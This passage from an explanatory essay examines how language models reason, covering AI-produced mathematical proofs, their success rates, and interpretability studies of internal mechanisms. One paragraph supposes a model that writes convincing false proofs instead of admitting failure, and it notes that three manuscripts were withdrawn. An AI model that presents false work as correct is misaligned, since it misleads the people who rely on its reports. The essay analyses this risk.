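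The calculation assumes that the list of lemmas is already known, though finding it is often the hardest part. Repeated attempts cannot prove a false lemma, and they help little if the model keeps making the same mistake. But the example shows how a model that could never write a thousand correct steps in a row can produce a correct proof of that length.

Some systems use this method openly. George Tsoukalas and colleagues built an agent in which a language model proposes ideas and Lean checks the steps. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Lean can also do some of the inference, since one tactic may carry out hundreds of routine steps. In those cases Lean does the kind of work that the model fails at on ProLong, much as a solver does when the model translates a problem for it.

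The famous proofs differed in how much they depended on these aids. People directed the teams of agents that divided up the two big formalizations. Alpöge's proof took about six weeks of joint work, after Claude alone had failed at least once. The Lean versions of the two VP ≠ VNP proofs settle whether the proofs are correct, but don't show how many attempts came before them.

OpenAI's October release seems to have depended least on outside help, because most of its results came from one prompt to one agent. The agent could still have made many false starts within a single run of several hours, but it must usually have recognized them itself, at least where Lean was not checking its steps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot judge a long argument at all.

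### What selected successes can show

These theorems show that language models can sometimes make long, original inferences. Estimating how often they succeed requires a count of all their attempts.

Two records include such a count. OpenAI's 372 groups of results came from about 4,000 open problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. In the other record, Terence Tao and Google DeepMind worked on 67 problems using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The system also did better when the prompt included encouragement with no mathematical content, such as "You can do this".

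People may also notice only the famous problems that happen to suit AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that this objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the challenge people most often named in advance. That is a fair point about the choice of problem, but there is still selection among attempts, since Claude had already failed in August.

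A model's reliability depends most on what it does when it fails, which success rates and famous theorems don't show. Suppose a model is given 4,000 problems, solves 372, and writes a convincing false proof for 5% of the others. It will produce about 181 false proofs, so about a third of all its proofs will be wrong. If it admitted every failure instead, it would solve the same problems and all its proofs would be right. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts, only 0.4%, but this is a minimum for the share with false proofs, because hardly anyone had understood the proofs by then.

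A proof checker rejects false proofs, so they waste only computing time. But it can do this only if someone has stated exactly what the result should be. Experts had written and examined such a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. A programmer could do the same for the operating theatre by stating formally that no two bookings may overlap. A checker would then reject any attempt to prove that the faulty function preserves this condition. Most software has no such statement, and nobody knows how to write one for a good research report, so people have to find the model's mistakes there themselves.

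## What studies of the models' internals find

Even a correct proof does not show how the model arrived at each line. Researchers with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can look inside the model. They can read its activity by recording the vectors in each layer and training a small program to recover information from them, such as the name of a state that the prompt doesn't mention. They can also alter the activity partway through a forward pass, often by copying in activity from a different prompt, and see how the output changes. Altering the activity gives stronger evidence of what the model uses, because a vector may contain information that later layers never use. If replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento, the model must have been using the state to produce its answer.

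### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the model identifies the state as Texas and then recalls its capital, and that it also associates Dallas directly with Austin.

The researchers built a replacement model, which approximates the original with 30 million units called features. A feature often corresponds to one recognizable concept. They then traced a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. The path continued from the "Texas" features, together with "capital" features, to features that make "Austin" the likely next word.

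This path describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by altering the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led it to continue with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

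This is strong evidence that the model used an unwritten intermediate result. However, both steps retrieve well-known facts, so the only inference is using the first fact to look up the second. The method also gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The Dallas example therefore doesn't show how often models take such steps internally.

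Other studies have found similar stages. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, early layers often identify the middle item and later layers use it. Many failures occur because the model identifies the item too late. Biran and colleagues corrected some of these failures by copying a later layer's result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the model from there. When a question allows a shortcut, the model may never represent the middle item.

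### Finding a rule and applying it

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied a task that is closer to deduction. One of their problems gives two rules and three facts:

- If A or B is true, then C is true.
- If D is true, then E is true.
- A is true, B is false and D is true.

Given a few worked examples and asked whether C is true, the model writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". To choose that first letter, it must already have found the right rule and fact. Hong and colleagues therefore examined the forward pass that produces the letter in Mistral-7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

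They changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D. Then they copied activity from one version into the other, one attention head at a time. (Each attention layer has several heads, which do their own matching and copying.) In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the heads that affected the choice between A and D fell into four groups, listed here roughly in the order of their layers:

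1. Rule-locating heads match the letter in the question with the conclusion of a rule.
2. Rule-moving heads copy the result to the place where the answer will begin.
3. Fact-processing heads attend mainly to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads attend mainly to the letter that the model should write.

These groups contain only 13 heads. To test whether those heads were enough, the researchers gave the model the question about C but held all its other heads at their activity for the question about E. They then removed each group in turn. In the table, 1 means the model preferred the right letter as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it preferred the wrong letter just as strongly.

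| Heads responding to the actual question | Preference for the right letter |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

The 13 heads were therefore nearly sufficient, and every group was necessary. But the two prompts differed only in the queried letter, so the test covered only the parts of the computation that depend on that letter.

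This mechanism mostly retrieves information by its logical role. For a question about C, the model finds the rule whose conclusion is C, then checks that rule's conditions. Prolog searches for proofs the same way, working backwards from the question. The larger Gemma, which had to handle "and" as well as "or", had additional heads that attended to those words. Changing "or" to "and" in the prompt showed that these heads strongly affected its answer.

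The models were not very accurate despite these orderly steps. The smaller Gemma wrote the right proof about 83% of the time and Mistral about 70%, even though their problems used only "or". Small three-layer transformers that the researchers trained only on this task were nearly always right, but their layers mixed the steps together, which made the mechanism harder to follow.

Hong and colleagues also traced the model's steps only on very short problems. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Brinkmann and colleagues of a small transformer that had learned to find paths through trees. It worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree in each layer. This is a longer chain of dependent steps, but the model had learned only this task.

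### Following a pattern with any words

A model that has learned an inference rule should be able to separate the form of a problem from its words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this separation in Llama3-70B, a Meta model. Each problem showed two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, all made from randomly chosen words. After "lamp frog lamp" and "tin hat tin", "rose drum" should continue with "rose", because the pattern is ABA. If the examples had followed ABB instead, the answer would be "drum". The model got 95% of these problems right.

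The researchers identified three groups of attention heads. In early layers, the first group represents a word by its role in the pattern, A or B. In middle layers, the second group uses the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, the third group retrieves the word that has the predicted role in the unfinished example.

To test the first two groups, they compared pairs of prompts such as these:

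| Pattern | First example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp frog lamp | rose drum | rose |
| ABB | frog lamp lamp | drum rose | rose |

Copying the heads' activity from the second prompt into the first shifted the model's predictions towards "drum", which isn't the right answer to either prompt. This shift is expected if the heads carry roles, because the model should then apply ABB to "rose drum". If they carried only words, the copying should have made little difference, because both examples end with "lamp" and both problems have the answer "rose".

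Disabling the heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when the researchers had disabled almost all the model's heads.

Yang and colleagues argue that these results contradict descriptions of language models as approximate retrieval engines. Because the words were random, the results do contradict a strong version of that view, that a model can only match familiar content. They are weaker evidence against Kambhampati's view, which allows for recombination. The last of the three stages is itself retrieval, and recognizing an ABA pattern is much easier than writing a proof.

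The separation was also imperfect, because the activity that represented a word's role still contained traces of the word itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain some content effects, though they did not test the explanation on syllogisms. If the form of an argument reaches later layers mixed with its subject matter, the plausibility of a conclusion could influence a judgement that should depend only on form.

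### Two ways to learn the same task

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on a similar task to find out when such a mechanism develops. As soon as a model's accuracy reached 95%, they tested for the mechanism by replacing the internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counting how often the model's answer switched to the one the opposite pattern required.

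| Words in the training vocabulary | Patterns in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

The models with 100 words and two patterns also solved new problems, so a reader could not have told from their scores alone that they used another method. Li and Webb suggest that these models relied on simple statistics about the words. After much longer training, models with small vocabularies did develop the role-based mechanism.

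The difference affects how models perform when the statistics change. In another experiment, each word appeared in only one role during training, and the researchers reversed the roles in the test. Models trained on 100 words and two patterns failed, while models with larger vocabularies still solved the problems. BERT had a similar weakness when it learned statistical cues from logic problems, but in this experiment the researchers could link the failure to the models' internals.

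The mechanism developed even in simpler networks without attention, provided the training data were varied enough. The small transformers learned the same task as Llama but shared only the first stage of its mechanism. To choose the final word, they gradually transformed their internal representations until the output layer could read the right word from them.

Pan and colleagues describe similar changes in small transformers trained on two-step questions. The models first memorized answers, then much later developed a mechanism for combining facts. They developed it sooner when the training data contained more examples of combined facts per individual fact. Ordinary text often contains too few such examples, which may be one reason large models have trouble combining facts without writing out the steps.

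### Words, roles and a Yale study

A model can't reason about "cats chase dogs" unless it can tell the sentence apart from "dogs chase cats". If it represented each sentence by adding together one vector for each word, the two would have the same total. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed combining each word with its role before adding:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject or object. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and Σ adds up the results for all the words. W and b convert the total into a vector of the required size. "Cats" therefore contributes different numbers as a subject than as an object.

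In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks learn representations of this form by themselves. They fitted the equation to the internal vectors of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Then, for each problem, they replaced the vectors in every layer with the equation's output and let the model answer.

Three of the six tasks require inference: arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting the output of short Python programs. The other three are transformations, such as rewriting a sentence in the passive voice. On every task, the model was nearly as accurate with the equation's vectors as with its own. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

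The researchers also used the equation to edit one part of a problem inside the model. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they could subtract the contribution of the 3 and add that of an 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. Other edits moved a word to a new role, so that "The economists stopped the polite tourists" became a sentence about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90% of the time on average.

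These results show that gpt-oss uses structured representations for both transformation and inference. They don't show how it gets from a problem to its answer, because the equation describes only how the model represents the problem. The researchers also chose the roles by hand. For the programs, one role was the second letter in the list assigned to the variable x, so part of the code's interpretation was already built into the equation. Structured representations also didn't guarantee correct answers, since gpt-oss solved only 76% of the syllogisms with its own vectors.

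Even the structure is only approximate. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a program to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that gpt-oss produced for the full stop at the end. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the model's vectors, but 96% from the more regular versions produced by the equation. McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks come close to being symbolic systems but don't fully become them. They also suggest that a network may form structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. That would explain why networks often make mistakes when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position.

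The paper appeared in August 2026 and is very probably the study that Yale publicized in October. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports only McCoy's comparison with a pointillist painting, whose dots form patterns when the viewer steps back. McCoy (2025) had already compared these representations to a pointillist painting in lecture slides, which used a Jackson Pollock painting to represent vectors without such structure.

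### Separating memory from reasoning

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues removed weights associated with memorization from language models. This reduced the models' recall of facts and accuracy in arithmetic more than their logical reasoning. Damaging memory should damage logic too if models answer logic problems mainly by recalling stored text, so the result suggests that at least some of what they use for logic is separate from what they use for recall.

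The arithmetic result complicates this conclusion, because arithmetic is also inference but behaved more like memory in this experiment. Models may store the answers to many small sums, much as people memorize multiplication tables. So the division inside a model may not match the one between retrieval and inference, and the same kind of task could involve both.

In 2024, Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents had influenced a model's answers. For reasoning questions, documents that demonstrated a procedure had more influence than documents that contained the answer.

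This makes it unlikely that the models were just repeating answers they had seen. They might have learned a general rule from the worked examples, or they might retrieve a familiar procedure and adapt it to the new numbers. Estimates of influence can't distinguish these two explanations, because the same documents would matter in both cases, but tests with unfamiliar content and longer problems could.

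### Long chains of thought

Most of these experiments examine how a model produces a single word or a short answer, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens. One mechanism that connects the forward passes producing those tokens is the iteration head, which Cabannes and colleagues identified in 2024. According to Pan and colleagues, such a head attends to the step the model has just written and carries its result forward. For example, when the model writes "Step 5" in a counting task, the head attends to "Step 4". The theoretical constructions use written steps in roughly this way.

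Nobody has yet traced a long proof in this way. McCoy and colleagues needed more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors to analyse gpt-oss on six kinds of short problem. The models in these studies are also much weaker than those that proved the theorems of autumn 2026, and outside researchers don't have the weights of the strongest models.

It is unclear what happens inside a model when it applies a rule correctly forty times and then gets it wrong. The model may use the same mechanism throughout, with a small chance of error at each step. Or, as the text grows, the model may have trouble finding the right earlier result or may switch to a shortcut. Researchers could test these explanations by copying internal activity from a correct step into the faulty one and seeing which parts restore the right answer.
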